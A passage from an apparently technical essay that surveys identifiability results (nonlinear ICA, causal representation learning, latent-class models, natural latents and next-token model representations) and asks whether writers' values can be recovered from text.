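Another approach relies on the shape of the factors' distribution. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) assumes that each factor's density has a sharp corner, as the Laplace distribution does at its peak, and that the mixing function is real analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function cannot create or remove a corner, so the corners show where the true axes are. If the observer knows the factors' distribution, only their order, their signs and possibly a shift remain undetermined. But Manring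 and Huang warn that on a bounded range, smooth functions can come arbitrarily close to the false solutions. Some factors confined to such a range therefore meet the theorem's conditions but cannot be recovered in practice, which would be a concern for values measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Author, date, community, genre and language

A good label for recovering values would shift people's values and leave everything else alone. Labels on text usually shift other things as well, with different consequences:

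- If a label changes the words people use for the same thought, it changes the mixing function, and the theorems no longer apply. An observer could treat vocabulary as another hidden factor, but that adds to the number of contexts required.
- If a label shifts beliefs or topics, the theorems for separate factors can still apply, but only if beliefs and topics are independent of values within each context. The observer would also have to work out which of the recovered factors are values.
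- If the observer aims only to recover the shifting factors as a group, any beliefs that shift along with the values end up in the group.

Community is probably the label across which values vary most. Members of a vegan forum and a hunting forum surely care about different things, but the forums also differ in topic, jargon and beliefs about animals, so much more than values would shift between them. It is also doubtful that the factors are independent within a community, because people who care more about animal suffering may also write about farming more often.

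If each author is treated as a context, there are enough authors to supply any required number of contexts. But the theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires every factor to have a smooth distribution within each context, and a person's values, if stable, hardly vary from one text to the next. A second text by the same author could instead serve as the auxiliary variable. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) describes a similar, established set-up in which the auxiliary variable is another view of the same item. But two texts by one person reflect the same education, dialect, favourite subjects and settled beliefs as well as the same values, and pairing the texts does not separate these.

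Vocabulary and topics change quickly with a text's date, while values probably change slowly. A network could recognize many texts from 2020 by the word "pandemic" alone. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which one observed variable was enough to identify the context. An earlier contrastive method classified the data very accurately but failed to recover the factors, because it could do this without learning the rest of the distribution. The iVAE, which models all of the data, did not have this problem. Its guarantee would still fail if the meanings of words changed over time, because the mixing function would no longer be constant.

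Genre, by contrast, mostly changes the circumstances of writing rather than the writer's values. The same person can write a eulogy and a complaint to the gas company with the same values, while the audience, tone and subject all change. Genre labels therefore provide little variation in values, but they may help remove the effect of circumstances, as in the combination with sparsity. Values would still differ somewhat between genres if different kinds of people write eulogies and complaints.

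Language is the least suitable of the five as a direct label because changing it changes almost the whole mapping from thoughts to words. A text and its translation express roughly the same thoughts, with the same beliefs and topics, so comparing them helps to separate meaning from wording but not values from beliefs.

Hyvärinen and colleagues allow combinations of labels, so an observer could compare communities within one genre, year and topic. This would remove some of the unwanted shifts but leave less text in each context. It wouldn't remove differences in belief, which are the hardest case.

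The label also can't be something the observer computes from the text. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that such a label generally makes the factors dependent within each context. Suppose a program marks a text as "strict" when the honesty and loyalty the writer expresses in it add up to more than 1. Among strict texts, low honesty implies high loyalty, even if the two are independent in the population. This dependence rules out many convenient labels, such as topics or sentiments assigned by a classifier.

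### Text is not a smooth function of values

A perfect label wouldn't solve the problem that text consists of discrete symbols. There are finitely many possible texts of up to 1,000 words but infinitely many combinations of ten continuous weights, so many combinations must lead to the same text. The mixing function therefore isn't invertible. Representing each text as a list of continuous numbers (an embedding) doesn't help, because identical texts get the same list.

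Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published version of their paper that the iVAE theorem also covers discrete data. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, explaining that a mapping from continuous factors to discrete observations can't be one-to-one. Their simulations with discrete data still suggest that the factors can be recovered, so the proof may be missing because of limits in current mathematics rather than because recovery is impossible.

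*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) instead treats both the hidden concepts and the text as discrete, and does not require the mapping between them to be invertible. As a result, some information is lost, and the concepts are at best approximately identifiable.

### An experiment with emotion labels

A preliminary study from 2025, *Towards the Identification of Latent Structures in Language Embeddings*, applied nonlinear ICA to real text. It used CEBRA, a contrastive learning method developed for recordings of brain activity, with text embeddings as the data and emotion labels as the auxiliary variable. This produced a low-dimensional space in which straight boundaries could separate the data, and runs from different random starting points agreed up to a linear map.

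The separation is unsurprising, since the training used the labels. The agreement between runs is more informative, because the random starting point mattered a lot in Locatello and colleagues' experiment with 12,000 models. But the runs could all have found the vocabulary typical of angry or joyful texts instead of the true factors, and there were no known true factors to check them against. If people assigned the emotion labels by reading the texts, the labels would also depend on the text, which could violate the assumption of independence within each context. Even if all the assumptions held, a linear map could still blend the factors, and the factors would be emotions rather than values.

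### How much text would it take?

The theorems described so far assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu gave the first analysis of contrastive nonlinear ICA with a finite sample. They showed that the method can separate the factors to a reasonable extent, and that the bound on the remaining blending shrinks as the sample grows. A more flexible network can represent the answer more accurately but needs more data to train.

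Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a specific rate. Let $\epsilon$ be 1 minus the average correlation between recovered and true factors. To reach that error with probability at least $1-\delta$, the required number of observations grows as

$$N = \Theta\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \Delta}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of factors and $\Delta$ measures how different the two most similar contexts are. Halving the error takes about four times as many observations, and doubling $\Delta$ halves the number required. Jiang's rule of thumb for an error of 0.10 is $500d/\Delta$, or 5,000 observations for ten factors when $\Delta = 1$.

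Jiang's own experiments give little support for these numbers. One used exactly 5,000 observations, ten factors and $\Delta = 1$, and the average correlations were only 0.35 to 0.47, which means errors of 0.53 to 0.65. In another, none of 15 training set-ups reduced the error at close to the predicted rate. When training started near the true answer, increasing the observations from 500 to 10,000 reduced the error from 0.576 to 0.513, whereas the formula predicts a fall to about 0.13.

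Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect training, and the improvement from a good starting point is some evidence for that. But the main experiment also had only five contexts for ten factors, and the variability condition requires 21. With so few contexts, the theorems give no reason to expect more data to lead to the true factors.

The formula has the same weakness, because $\Delta$ only measures whether each pair of contexts differs. The communities on the left–right line all differ from one another, so $\Delta$ is positive and the formula gives a finite sample size. Yet they fail the variability condition, and no amount of text from them would separate the ten values.

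## What if values influence one another?

Most of the results on auxiliary variables require the hidden factors to be independent within each context, and values probably are not. One value may even produce another. For example, someone who comes to care about security may start to care about conformity because it keeps the neighbourhood predictable. Causal representation learning allows for this. Its goal is to recover both the hidden variables and the graph of which causes which.

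Each value is now a function of its direct causes and of a private source of variation:

$$v_i = f_i\big(v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, u_i\big), \qquad p(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\big(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ lists the direct causes of value $i$, and the graph contains no loops. The factor $p_i$ is the mechanism that produces value $i$. The independence assumption now applies to the private terms $u_i$ instead of the values. For example, if $v_1$ is security, conformity might be $v_2 = v_1 + u_2$.

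One body of text can't reveal this structure. An observer could treat $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the real values and move the equation $v_2 = v_1 + u_2$ into the mixing function, and every text would have the same probability as before. To rule this out, the observer needs data from several environments in which something has altered the values themselves.

### Changing one value at a time

An intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more values and leaves the other mechanisms and the mixing function unchanged. It is perfect if the new distribution of each value it targets, such as security, no longer depends on that value's usual causes.

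Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, put no restriction on the form of the causal mechanisms and require only that the mixing function be smooth and invertible. They prove that two hidden variables can be identified from three environments, one without interventions and one for each variable with a perfect intervention on that variable. The observer needn't know which variable each intervention targets, but the mechanisms must not be fine-tuned to each other. For more variables, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each, so ten values would take 20 environments, and the observer must know which two environments target the same variable.

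A pair works because almost everything cancels. If two environments differ only in the distribution of security, then

$$\frac{p_e(x)}{p_{e'}(x)} = \frac{\tilde p_i(v_i)}{\tilde p_i'(v_i)},$$

where $v_i$ is the writer's security. Suppose security follows a bell curve with variance 1 in both environments, with mean 1 in the first and mean 0 in the second. The ratio is then $e^{v_i - 0.5}$. A text by someone with security 0.5 is equally likely in both environments, and a text by someone with security 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely in the first. The ratio therefore ranks writers on security, however strongly security is tied to their other values.

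The units of the values remain undetermined, and so does their order, except where the graph fixes it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventions could remove this ambiguity. They also show that this ambiguity does not affect the strength of each causal influence, if one measures strength by how much the joint distribution changes when the link is cut. An observer could thus learn that security strongly influences conformity without knowing the units of either.

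### Interventions that only alter a mechanism

Events often change how strongly a value's causes affect it, which the literature calls a soft intervention, but few cut the value off from its causes. Under a soft intervention, the ratio above becomes $\tilde p_i(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})/\tilde p_i'(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$, which depends on the causes as well as the value.

*Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) shows that when variables influence one another, an observer can still recover the whole causal graph, given enough different soft interventions on each variable. But a variable may stay mixed with any direct cause that also directly influences everything the variable influences. The paper calls this the surrounded-node ambiguity and proves that no method can remove it with soft interventions alone.

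In their example, security influences conformity, and conformity influences tradition. Tradition influences nothing, so it trivially meets the condition and may stay mixed with conformity. An observer could replace tradition with the sum of tradition and conformity. This false explanation would still fit the data, because the sum, like tradition, depends on conformity, and the mixing function can subtract the added conformity. Conformity can't be mixed with security in this way, because conformity influences tradition directly and security doesn't. A perfect intervention on tradition would expose the false explanation, because it would make true tradition independent of conformity, while the sum would still vary with conformity.

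Values are harder to recover separately when the graph has more links between them. If the ten values were ordered so that each influenced all the later ones, only the first could be recovered separately, and the estimate of the tenth could be a blend of all ten.

### What would count as intervening on a value?

Suppose a debating society tosses a coin to decide which students argue against free speech. The toss changes what the students say by changing their circumstances, $c$ in the notation $x = g(v, b, c)$, but it does not change what they care about. It is a nearly perfect intervention on the position that a speech expresses, because that position no longer depends on the speaker's convictions. An observer who treated the assigned speeches as an environment in which people valued free speech less would recover the assignment and mistake it for a value.

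Other events seem to change values, but they change much else too. A religious conversion can change how much a person cares about tradition, but it also brings new beliefs, new friends and a new vocabulary. Migration may change the language a person writes in, and with it the mixing function that the theorems require to stay fixed. If a country legalised assisted dying, people would write about it more often and perhaps more freely, but they might come to value autonomy more only over years, if at all. Random assignment wouldn't fix this. If a lottery decided who could emigrate, the emigrants and those who stayed would start out alike, but moving would still change many things about the emigrants at once.

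Jin and Syrgkanis raise the same worry about psychology in general, citing Markus Eronen's argument that a psychological intervention is likely to affect several psychological variables at once. Experiments on language models, whose internals can be altered directly, provide some evidence for this. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, gave two small models a questionnaire covering 17 values. Assigning a model a role, with a name, a job and a personality type, shifted an average of 14.6 values in one model and 7.7 in the other. Amplifying a single feature of the model's internal activity shifted an average of 4.3 and 4.2. Some of those shifts may be effects of one value on the others, which would occur even if an intervention directly changed only one value. The answers of small models are also weak evidence about people, although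 nobody has finer control over a person than these experimenters had over their models.

### Environments in which everything changes

If real events alter many values together, Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem for linear models would be more useful, because it allows every environment to change the strength of every causal link at once. It shows that having as many environments as hidden variables is enough to recover the graph, and to recover the variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity. In the worst case, the number of single-variable interventions required grows with the square of the number of variables. In simulations with five to ten variables, their method recovered the exact graph in about 80% of cases.

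The theorem requires linear influences, a linear mixing function and a causal graph that is the same in every environment. The private terms $u_i$ must all have different distributions, and at most one can be Gaussian. The environments must also vary in enough directions, so communities that differ along only one political dimension would presumably fail this condition for the same reason as before. Linear mixing is the least plausible of these conditions for prose.

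Differences between communities can also show which of two values causes the other. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, trace many of these results to exchangeability, which means that reordering a sequence of observations doesn't change its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if its observations were drawn independently given a hidden random parameter. Members of one community roughly fit this description, since their order doesn't matter but they resemble one another.

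Suppose that in every community, 80% of people who prize security also prize conformity, compared with 20% of everyone else. If half of a community prizes security, 80% of those who prize conformity also prize security. If 80% of a community prizes security, that figure rises to 94%. The proportions who prize conformity among people who do and don't prize security stay the same across communities, while the proportions calculated in the other direction change, which suggests that security is the cause. Reizinger and colleagues prove that the direction of causation can be identified if either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism linking it to the effect varies between communities while the other stays fixed, provided that the two would vary independently. But their theorem applies to two variables that the observer can see, so it would help only someone who had already recovered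 the values.

### Selecting texts instead of changing people

An observer who can't intervene on people can still sort their texts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use sorted texts to recover a few chosen concepts and ignore all the other hidden factors. They represent each text as a point $z$ in a space of many dimensions and define a concept as a linear map $A$ on that space. A text has the concept to degree $b$ if

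$$Az = b.$$

For a one-dimensional concept such as honesty, this becomes $a \cdot z = b$, where $a$ is a direction in the space. All texts with honesty of degree 2 lie on one flat slice (an affine subspace), and those with honesty of degree 3 lie on a parallel one.

The data consist of an ordinary corpus and several filtered ones. A filter for honesty of degree $b$ favours texts near the corresponding slice, so that the filtered corpus has the density

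$$p_b(z) \propto p(z)\exp\left(-\frac{(a \cdot z - b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the ratio of the density of a corpus filtered for degree 2 to that of one filtered for degree 0 is $e^{2(a\cdot z) - 2}$, up to a constant factor. This ratio increases with honesty and depends on nothing else. The unknown distribution $p(z)$ cancels, as it did with paired interventions, so the result holds however honesty is correlated with other values.

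Rajendran and colleagues prove that $n$ one-dimensional concepts are identifiable from typically $n+2$ corpora, one of them unfiltered. The order of the concepts and each one's unit and zero point remain undetermined. The filters must have Gaussian noise of equal spread and must combine the concepts in sufficiently varied ways. The number of corpora needed doesn't depend on the number of other dimensions. Five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions take about seven corpora, where most earlier theorems would need about 1,000, and ten values would take about twelve.

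Unlike nonlinear ICA, the method also works with labels computed from the text, because it does not assume independence. But it recovers whatever concept the filter selects for. If annotators select texts that sound honest, the recovered concept is sounding honest, and an assigned debate speech counts as much as a sincere one. Someone must also be able to recognise honesty in a text before the filtering starts. So the theorem helps measure concepts that people can already detect in writing, but it does not show how to infer a writer's values from those concepts.

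### Three texts by the same author

A different approach needs neither interventions nor filters, only several texts by each author. Suppose that authors come in $r$ types and that a type may combine values in any way, so that correlations between values are harmless. Each author writes a letter, a review and a forum post. Given the author's type, the three texts are independent, so the probability of themes $s$, $t$ and $w$ is

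$$P(s,t,w) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \pi_i\, p_{i1}(s)\, p_{i2}(t)\, p_{i3}(w),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of authors of type $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is that type's distribution of themes in the $j$th text.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that shows when this formula has a unique solution. For each kind of text, write the types' distributions as the rows of a table. The table's Kruskal rank $k_j$ is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. If every type has a positive share and

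$$k_1 + k_2 + k_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

then the data determine the shares and all the distributions, up to the labels of the types.

For three types, the ranks must add up to at least 8. Suppose the themes are honesty, loyalty and security, and each type writes about its favourite theme with probability 0.6 and about each of the others with probability 0.2. The three rows of each table are then linearly independent, so each rank is 3 and the sum is 9. If two types write identical forum posts, that table's rank falls to 1 and the sum to 7, which is too low. The observer then has only the letters and reviews to tell those two types apart.

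Two texts are not enough even when all three types differ. In a rival explanation, each type avoids one theme, writing about it with probability 1/15 and about each of the others with probability 7/15. If the types are equally common in both explanations, both imply that an author's letter and review share a theme 44% of the time, evenly split among the themes, and that the six mismatched combinations are equally likely. No number of such pairs could show whether authors have favourite themes or themes they avoid. This is the rotation problem again, because rotating the rows of the first table produces the second. A third text from each author would distinguish the two explanations, because all three texts share a theme 23.2% of the time if authors have favourites and 20.4% of the time if they avoid themes.

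The observer needs more texts when each one is less informative. If each text shows only whether its author condemns lying, three texts give 7 independent probabilities for 11 unknowns. Four give 15 for 14 unknowns but are still too few, because the possible distributions fill only 13 dimensions, as an old example by Leo Goodman shows. Allman and colleagues, who cite that example, prove that $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ yes/no texts are enough for $r$ types, for almost all parameter values. That is five texts for three types and 21 for a thousand, as long as the observer knows the number of types.

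Topic models are the classic application to text. They treat a document as a mixture of topics, each with its own distribution of words, so a document's words serve as the three texts. Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues (2012) proved in *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* that three-word documents are enough to recover the topics in the most popular topic model. Their method uses pairs of words to remove ordinary correlations and triples to find the remaining rotation. Arabshahi (2016), in *Spectral Methods for Correlated Topic Models*, extended the guarantee to a broad family of models with correlated topics. Some restriction on the topic proportions is unavoidable. Anandkumar and colleagues show that if the proportions followed a joint bell curve, the topics would be recoverable only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map.

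When the theorem is applied to values, its weakest assumption is that an author's texts are independent once the author's type is known, because those texts have much more in common than the author's values. The types can be defined to include the lasting similarities, since distinguishing even a great many types requires few extra texts. But the observer would then recover types such as "Scottish nurse who prizes loyalty and distrusts the government", and the theorem provides no way to separate the loyalty from the rest.

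### When must two observers agree?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which two observers with different models must still share a concept. This result may be a reason for optimism about identifying values. Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two pieces of data, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Each observer's variable satisfies mediation, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that variable. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

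She has that guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine the variable on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable must be a function of whichever he uses. It is sufficient because everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Their standard example is temperature. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and distant chunks are independent given the temperature.

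With two texts per author, the author types don't meet the redundancy condition, because a single letter identifies its author's type with a probability of only 0.6. As a result, two observers can agree about every pair of texts and still disagree about the types.

The conditions need to hold only approximately, so larger samples work better. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Either batch is nearly always enough to tell whether the coin favours heads, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. Any latent variable that makes the two batches independent must then leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Similarly, one could split an author's writings into two large halves. Someone who condemns lying in 8% of texts will do so at nearly the same rate in both halves, so any adequate model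 of that author must encode the rate.

But the rate is the product of care and occasions, and we can't separate the two using either half of the writings. Redundancy therefore holds for the rate but not for care. Mediation also fails, because authors with the same rate still differ in dialect and favourite subjects, which link the two halves. A variable that satisfied mediation would have to include everything lasting about how the author writes. Two observers could agree on all of this and still disagree about which part of it is the author's values.

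## What does a language model trained on text provably recover?

Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. During training, each model develops its own internal representation of the text. Two models that make the same predictions may have different representations, and several theorems establish how different these can be.

Given a context $x$, a model assigns each possible next token $y$ the probability

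$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

The embedding $f(x)$ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the context, and the unembedding $g(y)$ is a list of the same length that it stores for each token. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A higher total makes the token more probable.

Training rewards accurate probabilities, which depend on $f$ and $g$ only through their dot product. Suppose $f(x)=(1,2)$ and $g(y)=(3,1)$, so their dot product is $1\times3+2\times1=5$. A second model adds the second entry of every embedding to the first, giving $f'(x)=(3,2)$, and subtracts the first entry of every unembedding from the second, giving $g'(y)=(3,-2)$. The dot product is still $3\times3-2\times2=5$. These two changes, both shears, cancel for every context and token, so the two models give every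 text the same probability.

If the original model's first entry tracks honesty and its second tracks loyalty, the sheared model's first entry tracks their sum. The shear also changes the angle between the honesty and loyalty axes from 90 degrees to 45. The text therefore determines neither what a single entry means nor whether two directions are perpendicular.

### When equal predictions imply matching representations

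In 2021, Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved that, under a condition called diversity, the representations of two models that assign the same probabilities to text can differ by at most an invertible linear map, such as this shear. Diversity requires that the embeddings span the whole representation space and that the differences between unembeddings do too. In two dimensions, three tokens meet the second requirement if their unembeddings don't lie on one line. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends the theorem.

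The proof compares each token with a reference token $y_0$:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

Each token gives one linear equation for $f(x)$, and with as many independent equations as dimensions, the probabilities and unembeddings determine $f(x)$. Let the columns of the matrix $L$ be the unembedding differences for those tokens in one model, and let $L'$ hold the differences for the same tokens in the other. If the models make the same predictions, then $L^{T}f(x)=L'^{T}f'(x)$, and so

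$$f(x)=(L^{T})^{-1}L'^{T}f'(x).$$

The same matrix relates the two embeddings for every context.

Diversity requires more tokens than representation dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and representations with only on the order of a thousand dimensions. This makes diversity plausible, but it could still fail if the unembeddings all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

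Marconato and colleagues also determine what is still identifiable when the diversity condition fails. Suppose embeddings have three entries, but the unembeddings of all tokens have the same third entry. Embeddings of (1, 2, 7) and (1, 2, −40) then lead to identical predictions, so the third entry can be any function of the context. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when a linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the dot product, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that an optimal next-token predictor can still vary in directions that the unembeddings ignore. Two models with identical predictions could therefore differ in whether they store a clue to a writer's values in such a direction.

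### All or none

Researchers have often found that a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's representation of a text indicates a concept, such as whether the text is in English. Marconato and colleagues ask when this holds across models rather than in just one. They add a question to the text, such as "Is the text written in English?", and call the concept linear if a weighted sum of the numbers in the original text's embedding, plus a constant, equals the model's log odds of "yes" over "no" after the question.

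When the diversity condition holds, any other model with the same predictions has embeddings that are a linear transformation of the first model's. A weighted sum of the values in one model's embedding is then a weighted sum of the values in the other's, with different weights. So if one model has the linear property, every model with the same predictions has it too. Without diversity, this still holds for properties that involve only the parts of the representation that affect predictions.

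The question could also be "Does this writer care about honesty?" But the theorem would then be about how the model continues a text after that question, which depends on what people in the corpus tend to write after such questions, and those people may be wrong about the writer. The definitions also don't depend on meaning. Marconato and colleagues remark that random strings of characters could satisfy them.

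Real models seem to share more than the theorem guarantees. In many of them, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". When diversity fails, equivalent models are guaranteed to share this parallelism only in the part of the space that affects predictions, yet researchers see it in plots of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that diversity may hold in these models, or that the training method or architecture makes some equivalent models more likely than others.

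### Almost the same predictions

No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions. Researchers usually measure the difference between two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and next-token training in effect minimizes this divergence between the model and the text. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their predictions even when no linear map comes close to relating their embeddings.

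Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that each cluster contexts by their most likely next token. The second model rearranges the clusters and moves the unembeddings with them. Each context stays next to its own token, so the top prediction doesn't change, but the runners-up do. Lengthening the unembeddings shifts probability toward the top prediction in both models, until the runners-up have almost none. When the length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the best-matched directions of the two representations, which would be 1 if a linear map related them, never rose above 0.001.

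They also trained pairs of image classifiers. In one pair, the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and a correlation of 0.55. This shows that equally good models can differ internally. It doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions do, because the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which is not small. In simulations, wider networks learned more similar representations.

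A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), finds a measure of closeness that does guarantee similar representations. It compares the models' dot products directly, so an error on a very unlikely token counts as much as an error on a likely one. If no token's probability ever falls below $\tau$, a small KL divergence is enough after all, because

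$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. This makes the guarantee useless at any divergence a real model is likely to reach.

In the follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues also trained a "teacher" network on pictures of birds so that a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from its embeddings, and then trained "student" networks to imitate it. Students that minimized the KL divergence identified the birds about as well as the teacher, but linear classifiers recovered the attributes from their embeddings with accuracy barely above the 3% expected by chance. Students that matched the dot products kept much more of this information. Information about values could be lost in a similar way if values show mainly in the relative probabilities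 of words that a writer rarely uses.

One way around the problem is to compare models' predictions instead of their embeddings. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measures the distance between two contexts by how much a model's next-token probabilities differ between them. This distance doesn't change under a shear. Rankings of context pairs by this distance had an average correlation of 0.88 across ten models of several architectures, compared with 0.62 for rankings by distance between middle-layer activations. The models are therefore fairly consistent in which contexts lead to similar predictions, and less consistent in how their middle layers arrange those contexts.

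### From predictions to concepts

These theorems compare one model with another. *I Predict Therefore I Am* goes further and relates a model's embeddings to hidden concepts behind the text. Let $c$ be a list of discrete concepts, which may influence one another in any way. The concepts generate both the context and the next token:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c).$$

Given the concepts, the context has no further influence on the next token, so the concepts must include the grammar, dialect and subject that carry over from one word to the next, as well as anything the writer cares about.

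The theorem states that, under several conditions, the embedding is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts given the context:

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b.$$

The index $i$ runs over all combinations of concepts, and $A$ and $b$ are the same for every context. The derivation starts by splitting the log probability of a token into three terms:

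$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(c\mid x)+b_y-\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(c\mid x,y).$$

The first term is linear in the log probabilities of the concepts, and the second doesn't depend on the context. The third is the unwanted remainder. Subtracting the equation for a reference token removes it if it is nearly the same for both tokens, and most of the conditions are there to ensure this:

- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities, which takes enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training.
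- The diversity condition holds for the unembeddings of some set of "anchor" tokens.
- The mapping from concepts to text is approximately invertible. The context and next token together leave one combination of concepts with probability $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is close to zero.
- Seen without its context, one anchor token suggests nearly the same concepts as another. The difference must shrink faster than $1/|\log\epsilon|$.
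- In a given context, swapping one anchor token for another changes the log probability of any combination of concepts by at most a small number $\delta$.

Approximate invertibility suits text better than the exact invertibility that the nonlinear ICA theorems require.

The paper calls its conditions mild, but the last one is severe if it applies to every combination of concepts, as the proof assumes. If $\delta=0.01$, Bayes' rule implies that the ratio of two anchor tokens' probabilities can vary by at most about 2% between contexts, yet the proof derives the embedding from these ratios. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the approximation error disappears, but so does the variation in the ratios. The paper also states that the relation is exact when $\epsilon=0$, but the remainder then contains logarithms of zero unless a single token determines every concept, so that version doesn't seem well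 defined.

Even if the relation holds, it may be impossible to reverse. Ten yes/no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. An embedding has perhaps a few thousand entries, so many different beliefs about the concepts could produce the same embedding.

The experiments support a linear relation better than the proof does. In simulations with three yes/no concepts, adding observed variables made the concepts easier to infer, and linear classifiers then recovered them from the learned representations more accurately, as the theorem predicts. Simulations with four to eight concepts and random causal graphs also supported the linear relation.

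To test real models, the researchers took 27 concepts from a dataset of word analogies, each with two groups of texts that differ in that concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. For each concept, they computed the direction from one group to the other and trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, each classifier lined up closely with the direction for its own concept and much less with the other 26. This result agrees with the theory, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because a classifier trained to separate two groups tends to point from one to the other, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

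Methods that look for concepts without labels did less well on the same contrasts. One such method, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For all four kinds trained on Pythia models, the average correlation between a concept and its best-matching feature was below 0.8, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

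The theorem also covers only the last layer. The paper notes that linear structure often appears in the middle layers and sometimes fades before the output.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the model again gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but the reverse doesn't hold, because a model could arrive at the same wrong factors every time it is trained.

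Nelson and colleagues extend statistical identifiability to middle layers, allowing for some error. Suppose the model's outputs are identifiable and the layers after a given point stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. Then the representations that two training runs learn at that point match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. This factor is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%, so the guarantee is tight only if the later layers preserve distances very closely. They acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure.

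They then propose applying linear ICA to the finished representations. If the representations are nearly identifiable up to a linear map and their components are suitably non-Gaussian, ICA reduces the remaining ambiguity to the order and signs of the components, again with some error. The shear would no longer be a problem, because ICA would find the same axes in both models' embeddings.

In practice, this worked only partly for language models. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, measuring the average mismatch as a share of the representation's diameter. Reordering the components and flipping their signs left a mismatch of 21.9%. The best rotation reduced it to 15.0%, and the best linear map to 13.1%. ICA, which didn't use the correspondence between the two models, reduced it to 20.2%, a quarter of the best rotation's improvement. For a pair of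 masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an input, the best linear map left a mismatch of only 3.6%, and ICA achieved 59% of the rotation's improvement.

Agreement on the axes would still be statistical, meaning it would not show that the axes are the true factors. To show that, Nelson and colleagues assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process generating the data nearly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs its input perfectly. Smoothly moving a white square across a black image nearly preserves distances, but writing does not, because a small change in what someone cares about may change no words, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

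### Steering with a direction

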